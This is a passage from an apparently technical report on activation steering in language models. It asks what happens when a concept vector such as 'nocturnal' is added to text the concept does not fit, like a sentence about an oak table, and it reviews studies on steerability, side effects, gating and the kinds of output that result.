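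To test whether the vectors carry over to new contexts, Tan and colleagues added instructions such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the questions. Traits that were easy to steer without the instructions mostly remained easy to steer with them (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). Transfer tended to be worse when the instruction changed how the unsteered model behaved. The questions themselves stayed the same, and the paper describes this as generalising over "different prompts, rather than different inputs".

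Even if some of the traits don't apply to chatbots, that can't explain why the vector works on one question and backfires on the next, because the same model answers every question in a dataset. Perhaps a chatbot can no more subscribe to Hinduism than a table can be nocturnal, but the questions address the model as a speaker with opinions, and most readers would accept that.

How well a trait fits a chatbot might help explain why some traits are harder to steer than others. Willingness to accept a neutral new goal, which a chatbot could plausibly have, was among the easier traits. Preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, which makes less sense for a chatbot, was among the harder ones. Two examples aren't enough to establish this explanation, but the ranking of traits by difficulty was similar in the two models (a correlation of 0.77), so it would be worth having people rate how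 well each of the 40 traits fits a chatbot.

The score also limits what such a study can show, because it requires each input to have one answer that shows the concept and one that does not. A question about an owl's habits has both, but "The oak table stands by the window and" has no continuation that would count as showing the concept.

### Activation differences that disagree

Braun and colleagues asked whether better contrast pairs would make steering more reliable. They made steering vectors for 36 of the same datasets in seven ways. Some of the contrast pairs ended with the chosen answer, as in the earlier study, while others used instructions to show or avoid the trait, five worked examples, or a combination of these. They made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others in Llama 2.

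All seven methods moved the odds in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. The share of questions on which the odds moved the wrong way ranged from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst. The vectors were often very different, even when they were made for the same trait from the same questions. The cosine between two such vectors ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, which is almost a right angle.

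So vectors that point in quite different directions can steer a choice between two answers about equally well, as the invented vectors A, B and C did for owls and robins. Braun and colleagues' seven vectors might also have very different effects on other texts, but the study included only multiple-choice questions.

Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the contrast pairs' activation differences pointed in similar directions. This agreement predicted success better than the method used to make the pairs. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed well-separated groups along the steering vector.

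A short calculation suggests why agreement matters. For an input x, let g(x) be the direction in which a small change to the activation raises m fastest. If the push is small, adding αv changes m by about

α g(x) · v

so the steerability of x is roughly g(x) · v, and x moves the wrong way if the angle between g(x) and v is more than 90 degrees. If g(x) varies a lot from one input to another, no single vector can suit them all. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes a more detailed geometry, in which part of the steering vector lies at right angles to the direction of the concept. The effect of that part depends on the input, so two inputs with similar concept directions can respond very differently to the same vector.

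In the thesis that grew out of this work, Braun gives four hypotheses for why steering is unreliable:

- The vector may push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, or change other features that overlap with the concept.
- Adding the same vector every time may be too simple an operation to reproduce how the model represents the concept.
- The right coefficient may differ from one input to another.
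- The geometry of the activations may depend on context, so that a direction found in the training data is unreliable for new topics, styles or tasks.

The fourth hypothesis is the most relevant to the table. The difference between "nocturnal" and "diurnal" might correspond to a clear direction in texts about birds but to nothing in texts about furniture. Braun's experiments don't test this, because the test questions for each trait come from the same dataset as the contrast pairs. The questions also keep the same format throughout, since the seven methods change only how the vector is made. In the dataset on short-sightedness, for example, one question offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week, and one of the two answers always shows the trait. Braun concludes in favour of the second hypothesis.

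Even a test on new topics might not show what steering does outside a concept's domain. If a "nocturnal" vector made from owls and robins failed on bats, that would be evidence that the geometry depends on context, but bats are still within the domain of "nocturnal".

### What the readout can find

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tries to predict from the unsteered model which concepts can be steered. The method, called the logit lens, applies the model's readout step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Billa measures accessibility at a layer as the share of prompts for which the correct answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of", is already the most likely token there.

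For the steering experiments, Billa picks one answer as the target and computes a difference-of-means vector between the prompts with that answer and all the other prompts. Adding this vector on the other prompts should make the target answer more likely. The main test uses 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as "mammal" and "bird". Each answer has about 22 items, and each item appears in four sentence templates.

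Across five models, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise in the target's probability. Some of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

Billa also trained a small network to recover the correct answer from each layer, and distinguishes three regimes:

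- If even the network cannot recover the answer, the layer does not yet represent the concept, and no steering method can work there.
- If the network succeeds but the logit lens fails, the information is present in a form that a difference-of-means vector does not reach.
- If the logit lens succeeds too, ordinary steering works.

The middle layers of Gemma were in the second regime for every family of factual prompts Billa examined. A vector from London to Paris had no effect at layer 13 of 26, but at layer 22 it changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". This is false but not a category mistake, because a clock tower can be in Paris.

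Several of the 24 concepts are close to the examples used here. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Possible answers | Highest accessibility | Largest rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| mammal / bird | 0.415 | 13.2 |
| metal / wood | 0.375 | 16.7 |
| day / night | 0.131 | 6.4 |
| hot / cold | 0.108 | 2.4 |
| heavy / light | 0.006 | 0.4 |
| ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.0 |

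Steering works fairly well for mammal versus bird, which applies only to animals, but hardly at all for heavy and ancient, which apply to almost any physical object. All the prompts in this test were inside the concept's domain, since one of the two answers was correct for each. So steering can evidently work for a concept with a small domain as long as the inputs are inside it, and a large domain doesn't guarantee that steering will work.

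### "Wrong direction" failures

Billa also grouped failed prompts by five measurements of their activations and found four types of failure. The most common type, "wrong direction", made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures, depending on the family of prompts. In these failures, the activation had a negative projection on the steering vector. Billa's explanation is that "the model does not encode the concept for that prompt", which would make the failure a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a fault in the method.

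That explanation would also fit the oak table, since nothing in a text about furniture requires a model to represent the table as nocturnal or diurnal. But a negative projection does not show that the concept is missing. An ideal "nocturnal" vector would give robins a negative projection and tables a projection of zero. With that vector, the table would belong to a rarer type of failure that Billa calls "low engagement", which accounts for about 10 per cent of failures. In this type, projections are low and activations respond little to small disturbances.

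But if the vector were made by subtracting tables from owls, the table would have a negative projection too, because that vector also encodes being an animal. So we can't tell from the sign of the projection whether the concept is false of the input or doesn't apply to it.

The percentages come from three larger families of prompts, on arithmetic, geography and sequences, and two of these contain something like the case of the table. In the geography family, the target was "Spanish". The prompts to be steered toward it included "In Germany, people speak", where "Spanish" is wrong but is the right kind of answer, and "Paris is the capital of" and "Japan is located in", where it is the wrong kind of answer. In the sequence family, the target was "November", which is also the wrong kind of answer for some of the prompts, such as those on days of the week and letters of the alphabet. In the arithmetic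 family, the target was "9", which was the right kind of answer for every prompt.

Billa's experiment therefore steered some prompts toward answers that could not fit them, although this was not its purpose. The geography vector also resembles owls minus tables, because it contrasts questions about Spanish with questions about capitals and continents as well as other languages. It probably has a component for whether the answer should be a language, which would give "Paris is the capital of" a negative projection regardless of what information the model has about France.

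Billa defines a failure as a case where the model's most likely token "does not match the target", so whether the "wrong direction" failures include such prompts depends on what "target" means. If it means the answer the vector steers toward, the failures could well include many of these prompts. But Billa also notes that the correct token often ranks second to fifth in one type of failure, which suggests that "target" may mean the prompt's own correct answer. In that case, the failures are questions the model got wrong, and they provide no evidence about concepts that do not apply.

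Billa does not report the results separately for languages, capitals and continents. A reanalysis could do so by comparing how much steering raises the probability of "Spanish" after "In Germany, people speak" and after "Paris is the capital of". This would be an imperfect substitute for testing a sentence like "The table is nocturnal", because "Paris is the capital of Spanish" sounds more like bad grammar.

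### Fifty unrelated prompts

Billa's most direct evidence about other texts is a measurement of side effects, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered probabilities on 50 prompts unrelated to the steered concept. In Gemma, the divergence was 0.033 for the day/night vector and 0.010 for mammal/bird. If the logarithms are natural, 0.033 is about what results when one word's probability rises from 50 to 63 per cent and all the others shrink in proportion. The day/night vector evidently affects the model's predictions on unrelated text.

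These numbers are hard to apply to the table, partly because "unrelated" need not mean "outside the domain". A prompt about what owls eat isn't about day and night, but the concept still applies to owls, which can be nocturnal. The paper does not describe the 50 prompts. The divergence also combines every change in the probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the vector made "night" or some arbitrary word more likely.

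The length of the vector may matter more than its content. Across 27 concepts, the rank correlation between length and divergence was 0.96. The day/night vector is about 1.7 times as long as the mammal/bird vector, which could be why it had the larger side effect. Without random vectors of the same lengths for comparison, we can't tell whether any of the divergence came from the concept itself.

### Other models and tasks

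In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Much of their study concerns function vectors, which are meant to make a model do a task without seeing examples of it. To make one for naming capitals, they ran the model on prompts with worked examples, averaged the output of each selected attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) and summed the averages.

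They tried this on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. With the default settings, the vector reached at least 90 per cent of the model's five-example accuracy in only 20 per cent of the combinations of model and task. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52 per cent. Poor settings therefore explained many of the failures, but some models did not respond at any layer. The tests used pairs of words that fitted the task, such as a country and its capital, so they did not measure what the vector for capitals does to an unrelated word such as "table".

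*When is Your LLM Steerable?* analyses 1.4 million outputs from a design that combined each of 150 concepts with the same 50 prompts. Averaged over all steering strengths, between 11 and 23 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. The researchers deliberately avoided combinations in which the concept does not apply, which this design could easily have produced. They rejected the concepts from AxBench, an existing steering benchmark, because many were too specific for a wide range of prompts. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it excluded the cases this report is about.

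Their results do support the point about broad and narrow concepts. Properties of form, such as emojis or capital letters, can appear in a response to almost any prompt, but steering toward them succeeded in only 7 to 15 per cent of attempts. Steering toward behaviours that suit some prompts better than others, such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning, succeeded in 13 to 30 per cent.

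*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) instead changes the task, taking vectors for writing styles made in one setting and using them on summaries and emails. Second-person narration and text organised under headers transferred poorly, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. Headers are unusual in an email, as is addressing the reader as "you" in a summary, but both are possible. The results show that a vector's effect depends on the task, even when the style could apply to every task.

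*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to varying whether a vector is applied within its domain. It uses logic problems, some about entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and some about contradiction. The vector is the difference between contexts in which the model succeeded and contexts in which it failed. Adding it to every problem at a coefficient of 1.5 or more made performance on entailment collapse, but adding it only to the contradiction problems had no side effects on the benchmark.

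The second result is unsurprising, because the entailment problems no longer received the vector. The first is more informative, because it shows that steering can help with one kind of problem and ruin performance on another. But the entailment problems were not outside the concept's domain, since it makes sense to ask whether any two statements contradict each other. The case most resembles a vector for nocturnal habits spoiling a text about what owls eat.

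### Four causes of the same low score

A low score for a "nocturnal" vector on a text about a table could have at least four causes, and three of them can also lower the score on texts about birds.

| Cause | Texts about birds | Text about a table | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no usable direction for the concept | Weak or erratic effect | Weak or erratic effect | See whether the differences from the contrast pairs agree |
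| The layer or coefficient is wrong | No effect, or incoherent text | No effect, or incoherent text | Search other layers and coefficients |
| The vector encodes something else | Effect depends on an irrelevant feature | Effect depends on the same feature | Change that feature and leave the concept alone |
| The concept does not apply | Vector works as intended | Unknown | Change only what the text is about |

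When a model has no usable direction for a concept, the recipe still produces a vector, because the two averages it subtracts are almost never equal. *IDEEA* (2026), which steers individual attention heads, reports that a probe for the concept does no better than chance at many of them. Steering at those heads adds noise and makes the output worse without producing the behaviour. An experimenter who tried such a vector for "nocturnal" only on prompts about a table might conclude that the concept does not apply to furniture, when the vector would have failed on owls too.

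The evidence on which layer to steer is mixed. Tan and colleagues found one good layer per model for nearly all their traits, whereas *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the best region of the network depends strongly on the concept. The results possibly differ because the traits all shared a multiple-choice format, so every vector had to influence the same kind of answer token. For the table, nobody can search for the layer where steering works best without first deciding what counts as working. The obvious solution is to choose the layer and coefficient on birds and keep them for the table, although the later layers may process the two texts differently.

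Steered models also write incoherently or change the subject when the concept does apply. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a comparison of many behaviours, steered models often abandoned the user's request and displayed the steered behaviour instead. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. The tests included personality traits, which a model can display in almost any conversation.

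A vector that encodes something other than the intended concept is the hardest case to recognise, because steering with it can succeed for the wrong reason. Tan and colleagues found the effect of the answer letters only because they split their results by letter. If a "nocturnal" vector put lamps in the text about the table, as vector C does, the lamps could look like a special effect of steering outside the domain, but the same vector might also put lamps in a text about an owl in a living room.

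If the vector does work on birds, the experimenter still needs a different score for the table. Suppose they adapted the multiple-choice format and asked, "Is the oak table nocturnal?", with "Yes" as the answer that shows the concept. A vector that made the model answer "Yes" would count as a success, while one that left it firmly at "No" would have a steerability of zero, the same as a vector that did nothing.

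## How steering differs from saying that the table is nocturnal

Someone who says "The table is nocturnal" picks out a table and makes a claim about it. Steering adds a list of numbers to a model's activations without picking out anything. Theories of category mistakes are about sentences, so they may not apply to steering.

### An argument from the missing subject

The argument that they do not carry over has two premises and a conclusion:

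1. A category mistake applies a predicate to a subject, and the sentence is odd because the two do not fit.
2. A steering vector adds a property to the activations without applying it to any subject.
3. So there is no misfit in the steering itself, and a presupposition about the subject cannot fail in the way it fails in a sentence.

The first premise holds on nearly every theory. The table is at fault whether "nocturnal" requires an animate noun, a certain type of object or something with a daily pattern of activity. The second premise fits the formula h ← h + αv, which has no term for a subject. One can add any vector to any activation with the same number of dimensions, so the addition is always defined.

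Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence. Steering also lacks a counterpart to this test, because a negative coefficient pushes toward "diurnal", which is not the same as "not nocturnal".

Steering can still lead the model to write a category mistake. If it continues "The oak table stands by the window and" with "sleeps until dusk", the sentence attributes nocturnal behavior to a table, and theories of category mistakes apply to it as they would to any other such sentence. They don't apply to the steering that led to it, so the argument rules out a category mistake only in the steering itself.

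Someone who says that the table is nocturnal has already chosen the subject, and listeners have to interpret the sentence as best they can. A steered model can instead choose a subject that suits the property, for instance by writing that an owl calls outside the window.

Steering a single token may be enough to change what a model goes on to write. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, then let the model continue without steering. Across four models and five tasks, including refusal, politeness and answer format, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse the request. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the altered activations or the words already written carry the effect forward. If the words do, a "nocturnal" vector would only have to make the model write "owl",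 and the rest would be ordinary text about an owl.

### A table and a cat

Suppose an experimenter adds the "nocturnal" vector at every token of the text "The cat sleeps under the oak table", including both "cat" and "table". The model might then describe a cat that hunts at night, which would not be odd. Adding the vector only at "table" would come closer to saying that the table is nocturnal, if the model stores its information about the table at that token.

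Models do this to some extent. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tests whether one can read an object's state from the activations at different words. In texts about several beakers, reading from the words for the wrong beaker barely beat a baseline that used no language model. In texts from a simulated game world, however, reading from the words for a different object was only 1 to 3 per cent worse than reading from the words for the object itself.

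*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) changes the activations instead of reading them, using texts that contain two entities, each with its own attribute. Replacing the activations for one entity's attribute made the model give the new attribute for that entity and the original one for the other. Both the entity's token and the next one carried information about which attribute went with which entity, so an experimenter might have to steer both "table" and the token after it.

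The closest existing method to steering only at "table" is REMEDI, which Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, applied to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It turns a phrase such as "plays the oboe" into a vector and adds that vector at a single token, such as "John":

h_John ← h_John + W h_attr + b

Here h_attr is the model's average activation for the phrase, and W and b are a trained matrix and vector. After the change, the model is more likely to continue "John went to work at" with "the concert hall". The added vector does not depend on John, so this is ordinary steering applied to a single token. On a benchmark of invented facts about real things, GPT-J gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 98.2 per cent of cases with this method, compared with 80.2 per cent when the prompt stated the new fact.

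In this kind of steering the property has a subject, so the second premise of the argument fails. A vector made from the phrase "is nocturnal" might also carry the presupposition that subtracting robins from owls removes. The model could then describe something other than a table. When Hernandez and colleagues gave the mathematician Leonhard Euler the attribute of working in opera, GPT-J described a composer born in Venice. They measure this change by comparing how the model completes "Leonhard Euler is" with and without the added attribute, and the same comparison could show whether the model still describes a nocturnal table as a table. But a mathematician could have composed operas, and the paper's other examples also give things attributes they could have had.

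Comparing the two ways of steering the cat and the table requires adjusting the coefficient. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used coefficients up to 3 when steering every token, but up to 50 or 80, depending on the model, when steering only the last token of the prompt. At the same coefficient, steering only "table" might therefore be too weak to have any effect. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) finds that changing the tense of a prompt requires steering all its verb tokens, so a text that mentions the table three times may also need steering at every mention.

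### No prompt produces the same activations

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. If such a prompt existed, one could regard the steering as a statement and look for its words.

One could list all possible prompts, and each produces particular points in the continuous space of activations. A steering push lands exactly on one of those points with probability zero, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction.

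The proof needs more than this, because a difference-of-means vector is not random but comes from the model itself. Let r̃ be a steered activation for one prompt and r′ an unsteered activation for another. Both depend on the model's weights Θ, and so does their squared distance

g(Θ) = ‖r′ − r̃‖²

For the models in question, g is an analytic function, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so Mishra and colleagues need only one choice of weights for which the distance is not zero, and they construct one. The probability of a match is therefore zero for randomly drawn initial weights, and they rely on an earlier result that ordinary training preserves this property. They also consider a vector designed to force a match at one token, and find that the match almost surely breaks at the next.

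The proof assumes that the network has a smooth activation function and computes with exact real numbers, whereas computers round. It also assumes that each side of the contrast has at least two texts, that the texts vary in length, and that the texts on one side never all have the same token at the same position. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical sets, but a set in which every text begins with "The" violates it. The proof does not cover such sets, though its conclusion probably holds for them too, since the counting idea does not depend on the assumption.

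The experiments used three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, with ten prompts for each of two vectors, one for refusal and one for an "evil" persona. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed to match even the first token when the activations were steered.

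The theorem holds whether or not the concept applies. It covers a "nocturnal" vector added to a text about an owl or a table, with a coefficient of 0.001 or 10. A model that reads "The table is nocturnal" is never in exactly the same state as a model steered toward "nocturnal", so experiments with odd sentences and stories cannot replace experiments with steering. The sensible way to compare steering with prompting is by what the model writes in each case.

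### Whether a nearby prompt would do

A prompt may not need to match the steered activations exactly. If its activations were close enough, the model would write nearly the same text, because very small changes in activations make only small changes in the probabilities. Close matches can exist without exact ones. For example, a random real number is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions as close to it as one likes. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so there must be gaps between their activations, but the theorem does not determine how wide the gaps are, and Mishra and colleagues leave this question to future work.

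Two of their tests bear on this. In the first, they looked for the closest prompt by taking the closest token at each position. This usually returned the original prompt, which did not reproduce the effect of steering. In the second, they put worked examples of the steered behaviour in the prompt. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model behaved much more like the steered one, but its activations were further from the steered activations than with no examples. Two states can evidently lead to similar behaviour without being close together. Both tests cover only a tiny part of the possible prompts, and the first considered only prompts of the original length.

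Zhu and Zhu give the objection some mathematical support. An attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens before it. Adding a vector to one of those tokens can change both its weight and what it contributes to the average. Under certain conditions, a suitable vector makes the head's output exactly what it would be if the prompt had contained one more token. When the token the head is reading from changes, the match may become inexact, but the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the set of states where the match is exact.

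This does not contradict the theorem that no prompt matches the steered activations, because different activations can lead to the same output from a head. But the result covers one layer at a time, with the rest of the context held fixed. Zhu and Zhu do not extend it to the whole model, and the vector is tailored to a particular extra token. They report that such vectors correlate highly with difference-of-means vectors. This makes it more plausible that ordinary steering acts somewhat like an added word, though not that a "nocturnal" vector acts like the word "nocturnal".

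### Fitting the push to the input

Some recent methods adjust the push for each input. A method that pushed less when the concept did not apply would be responding to something like a failed presupposition.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose a separate coefficient for each layer and token. They collect activations from prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour and keep only the main directions in which their examples vary. The coefficient is then the largest α for which

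d(h + αv) ≤ ε

where d is the distance from the centre of those activations, measured relative to how much they vary in each direction, and ε is the distance within which 95 per cent of them lie. The method therefore pushes every activation as far along the vector as the range allows. One that is already near the far edge gets little or no push, whereas one at the centre still gets a push out to that edge.

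Across six models and seven datasets, the method had an average rank of 1.67 among four methods, compared with 1.93 for the runner-up and 3.07 for a fixed coefficient of 1. In one free-writing test with Gemma 2 2B, the method changed 92 per cent of the answers that had lacked the behaviour and the fixed coefficient changed 93 per cent, while the runner-up produced broken text and changed 1 per cent.

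If no coefficient brings the activation within the range, the method uses the one that brings it closest. It therefore has no rule for leaving an input alone when it is too unlike the examples, and it may not even detect that a text about a table is unlike them. In the idealised model from earlier, a text about an owl is a sum of parts for prose, animals and nocturnal habits, while a text about a table has parts for prose and furniture. Suppose these parts are all at right angles and equally long. The owl and robin texts are all about animals, so keeping only their main directions of variation discards the difference between animals and furniture. The table text then lies halfway between the owl texts and the robin texts. The method would treat it like a text about an animal active at twilight, with a coefficient only 0.5 smaller than a robin text's.

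*IDEEA* varies the steering direction with the input. It groups the activations on each side of the contrast into two to six clusters, then pairs clusters across the two sides so that the directions between them agree as closely as possible. For a new input, it uses either the direction best aligned with the input's activation or the nearest cluster's direction. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The better version raised a combined score for truth and informativeness by an average of 34.2 per cent over six unsteered models, compared with 17.4 per cent for the best rival. In Llama 2, 8 per cent of its answers were refusals, compared with 31 per cent for a method that used a single direction at the same kind of location.

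These gains fit the earlier suggestion that the best direction varies from input to input. But every activation has a nearest cluster, however far away it is, so a text about a table would get a direction too. One could add a rule against steering when the nearest cluster is too distant, but distance is not the same as the concept failing to apply. Suppose the contrast texts are short English descriptions of rooms, each with an owl or a robin in it:

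| | Activation probably close to the source texts | Activation probably far from them |
|---|---|---|
| "Nocturnal" applies | A similar room with a robin in it | A German poem about an owl |
| "Nocturnal" does not apply | The same room without the bird | A German poem about a table |

A limit on distance distinguishes the columns of this table, but the question about the oak table concerns the rows. The limit would allow steering in the empty room and prevent it in the owl poem.

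### A test that the input must pass

Conditional steering uses a gate, a test that decides whether to add the vector at all:

h ← h + g(h) αv

where g(h) is 1 if the input passes and 0 if it does not. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, base the test on a second vector, the condition vector, which they make by contrasting prompts on a chosen topic with other prompts. An input passes if the cosine similarity between its activation and the activation's projection on the condition vector is above a threshold, or below it if that separates the example prompts better. With a gate for harmful requests, the model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3 per cent of them, up from 19.3 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent. Without the gate, the same kind of vector made models refuse harmless requests as well.

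Other gates are graded. *SHIFT*, a 2026 method for image generators, adjusts the strength of the push to the concept's relevance to the prompt, reducing it to zero if the prompt is unrelated. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate gate for each component of the activation, steering a component only if its current value is more probable given the unwanted concept than given the desired one. Combining these gates with a graded gate for the whole activation reduced the share of Gemma 3 4B's continuations that were toxic from 6.52 to 0.48 per cent. With the graded gate alone, the share was 3.52 per cent.

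The gates in *GAPS* test whether an unwanted concept is present, not whether it could apply. "Nocturnal" is absent from a text about a robin and from a text about a table, but only the robin could have been nocturnal. Comparing two probabilities also selects one alternative even when both probabilities are tiny. If the alternatives were "diurnal" and "nocturnal", a component would be classified as one or the other even if its value were far from any in the owl and robin texts.

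A topic gate comes closer to testing whether a text is in the concept's domain. One could make a condition vector by contrasting texts about animals with other texts, and add the "nocturnal" vector only when a text matches the condition. The same contrast produces a category vector, but here it is used to read the activation rather than change it. Lee and colleagues found that restricting a model to one topic worked better for topics that were semantically distant from the others, such as hate speech, than for closer ones, such as legal opinions. Animals and furniture are probably far enough apart.

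But such a gate would contain the experimenter's view of where "nocturnal" applies, so its success would not show that the model has such a view. A text's topic also doesn't exactly match the concept's domain. "The cat sleeps under the oak table" would pass because it is about an animal, and the method of Lee and colleagues would then steer everything the model wrote next, including anything about the table. A text about the robot vacuum cleaner that runs at night would fail, although "nocturnal" arguably applies to the vacuum cleaner. A condition vector for having a daily pattern of activity would suit both the cat and the vacuum cleaner better, but it would still have to distinguish what the text is about from what it merely mentions.

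## What steered models say when the concept is foreign to the text

A "nocturnal" vector could affect a sentence about an oak table in at least seven ways. Each has occurred at least once in published demonstrations and experiments, but these had other aims and mostly steered toward a topic or a landmark, so they are only indirect evidence of what a steered model would write about the table.

### Seven outcomes

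The invented continuations below complete "The oak table stands by the window and".

| Outcome | Invented continuation | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change | "holds a vase of dried flowers." | Nothing that a reader would notice |
| Intrusion | "an owl calls from the garden." | Something nocturnal enters the text |
| Associated words | "gleams under the lamp all night." | Words that go with nocturnal things become more common |
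| Recategorised subject | "sleeps there until dusk." | The table has become an animal |
| Reinterpreted predicate | "stays empty until the late supper guests arrive." | "Nocturnal" now means that people use the table at night |
| Remark on the mismatch | "is nocturnal, if one can call a table that." | The text includes a comment on the misfit |
| Breakdown | "night the night owl the the night" | The text no longer makes sense |

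In the earlier example with four possible next words, vector A caused no visible change, vector B produced an intruding owl, and vector C produced the associated word "lamp". Recategorising the table is a form of accommodation, while reinterpreting "nocturnal" is coercion or metaphor. Outcomes can occur together, as when an owl wakes the table.

If a model simply wrote "is nocturnal", the output would be hard to classify until the following text showed which way the model had repaired the category mistake. If nothing repaired it, the output would arguably be a breakdown too, since it would be grammatical but wouldn't make sense.

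### Weddings in unrelated text

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* gives clear examples of a steered concept appearing in unrelated text, using GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One vector was the difference between the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". After the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", the unsteered model wrote "I'm sorry, I can't help you." With the vector added, the speaker said they would talk about the wedding in an episode of "Wedding Season". When the vector was scaled by a coefficient of 100 (typical values are below 15), the text became incoherent but still contained the word "wedding".

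*Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* includes a similar case that combined several wedding vectors. After a sentence about science as the antidote to superstition, the model continued "I'm not a wedding expert" and then discussed people who decide to marry. One reader commented that the weddings had little to do with the prompt. The model dropped science and began a new sentence, rather than describing science as married or engaged. Changing the subject this way is harder when the prompt stops mid-sentence, as in "The oak table stands by the window and", although continuing with "an owl calls from the garden" comes close to doing so.

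The 2023 experiments also measured how a wedding vector changed the model's perplexity on existing text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, and it is lower when a model predicts a text better. With a coefficient of 1, the vector lowered perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and by only 0.6% on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead lowered perplexity by 11% on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13.2% on the others.

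Although that looks like "no visible change", the wedding vector at the best layer put wedding words into more than 90 per cent of completions, compared with about 2 per cent without it. The two results come from different layers, but they would be compatible even at the same layer. Suppose a vector gives wedding words an extra 2 per cent of the probability at every step. A completion of 40 tokens then has a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one, since 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55. In an existing text without wedding words, each word loses 2 per cent of its probability, so the perplexity rises by only about 2 per cent. And once the model has written "wedding", it will probably stay on the subject.

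Similarly, a "nocturnal" vector might barely change the model's predictions for an existing furniture catalogue but still put an owl into most of the catalogues the model writes itself.

### From no effect to gibberish

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to repeat Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a different landmark. The vector was the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of 32. Two prompts and two coefficients were enough to produce four different results:

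| Prompt | Coefficient 8 | Coefficient 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model poses as a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, or perhaps a hint of French food and culture | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

The French food result comes closest to the associated words in the table of outcomes, but the effect was so slight that Louapre was not sure of it. The other results show that the same coefficient can be too strong for one prompt and barely sufficient for another, even though neither prompt mentions the tower. So if a "nocturnal" vector left a text about an owl coherent but made a text about a table incoherent, the reason might not be that "nocturnal" applies to owls and not to tables. An experimenter would need several texts of each kind to find out.

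With a coefficient below 5, the answers were much like those of the unsteered model. As the coefficient rose from 5 to 10, the answers mentioned the tower more often but became less fluent and less relevant to the request. Above 10, the model stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E E". These results are averages over 50 prompts.

Louapre then tested 400 prompts with the best coefficient, 8.5, which was about half the typical size of an activation at that layer. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The averages were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. When Louapre instead told the unsteered model to mention the tower in every answer, the average for fluency was 1.55.

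The harmonic mean of the three scores averaged only 0.44 with steering, compared with 1.67 for the instruction. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, so the harmonic mean is zero if any score is zero and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.44 therefore implies that at least 56 per cent of the steered answers failed completely on at least one of the three scores. The separate averages might instead suggest that most answers were moderately fluent texts with a moderate amount of Eiffel Tower in them.

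A steered model can also become incoherent before the concept has any visible effect. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test in which Gemma 3 models of several sizes were steered with a vector for "owl" minus "hawk" and asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The smaller models answered "owl", but the largest ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. A caracara is a bird, so "owl" is a wrong answer but not an inapplicable concept. If a large model wrote nonsense about the table without mentioning anything nocturnal, it might only be responding as large models do when steering conflicts with something they know.

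The same test used the owl vector on five simple Python programming questions. This is much closer to the case of the table, because code is neither an owl nor a hawk. But the reported results cover only how much worse the answers became as the coefficient rose, not whether any of the programs mentioned owls.

### When the subject changes

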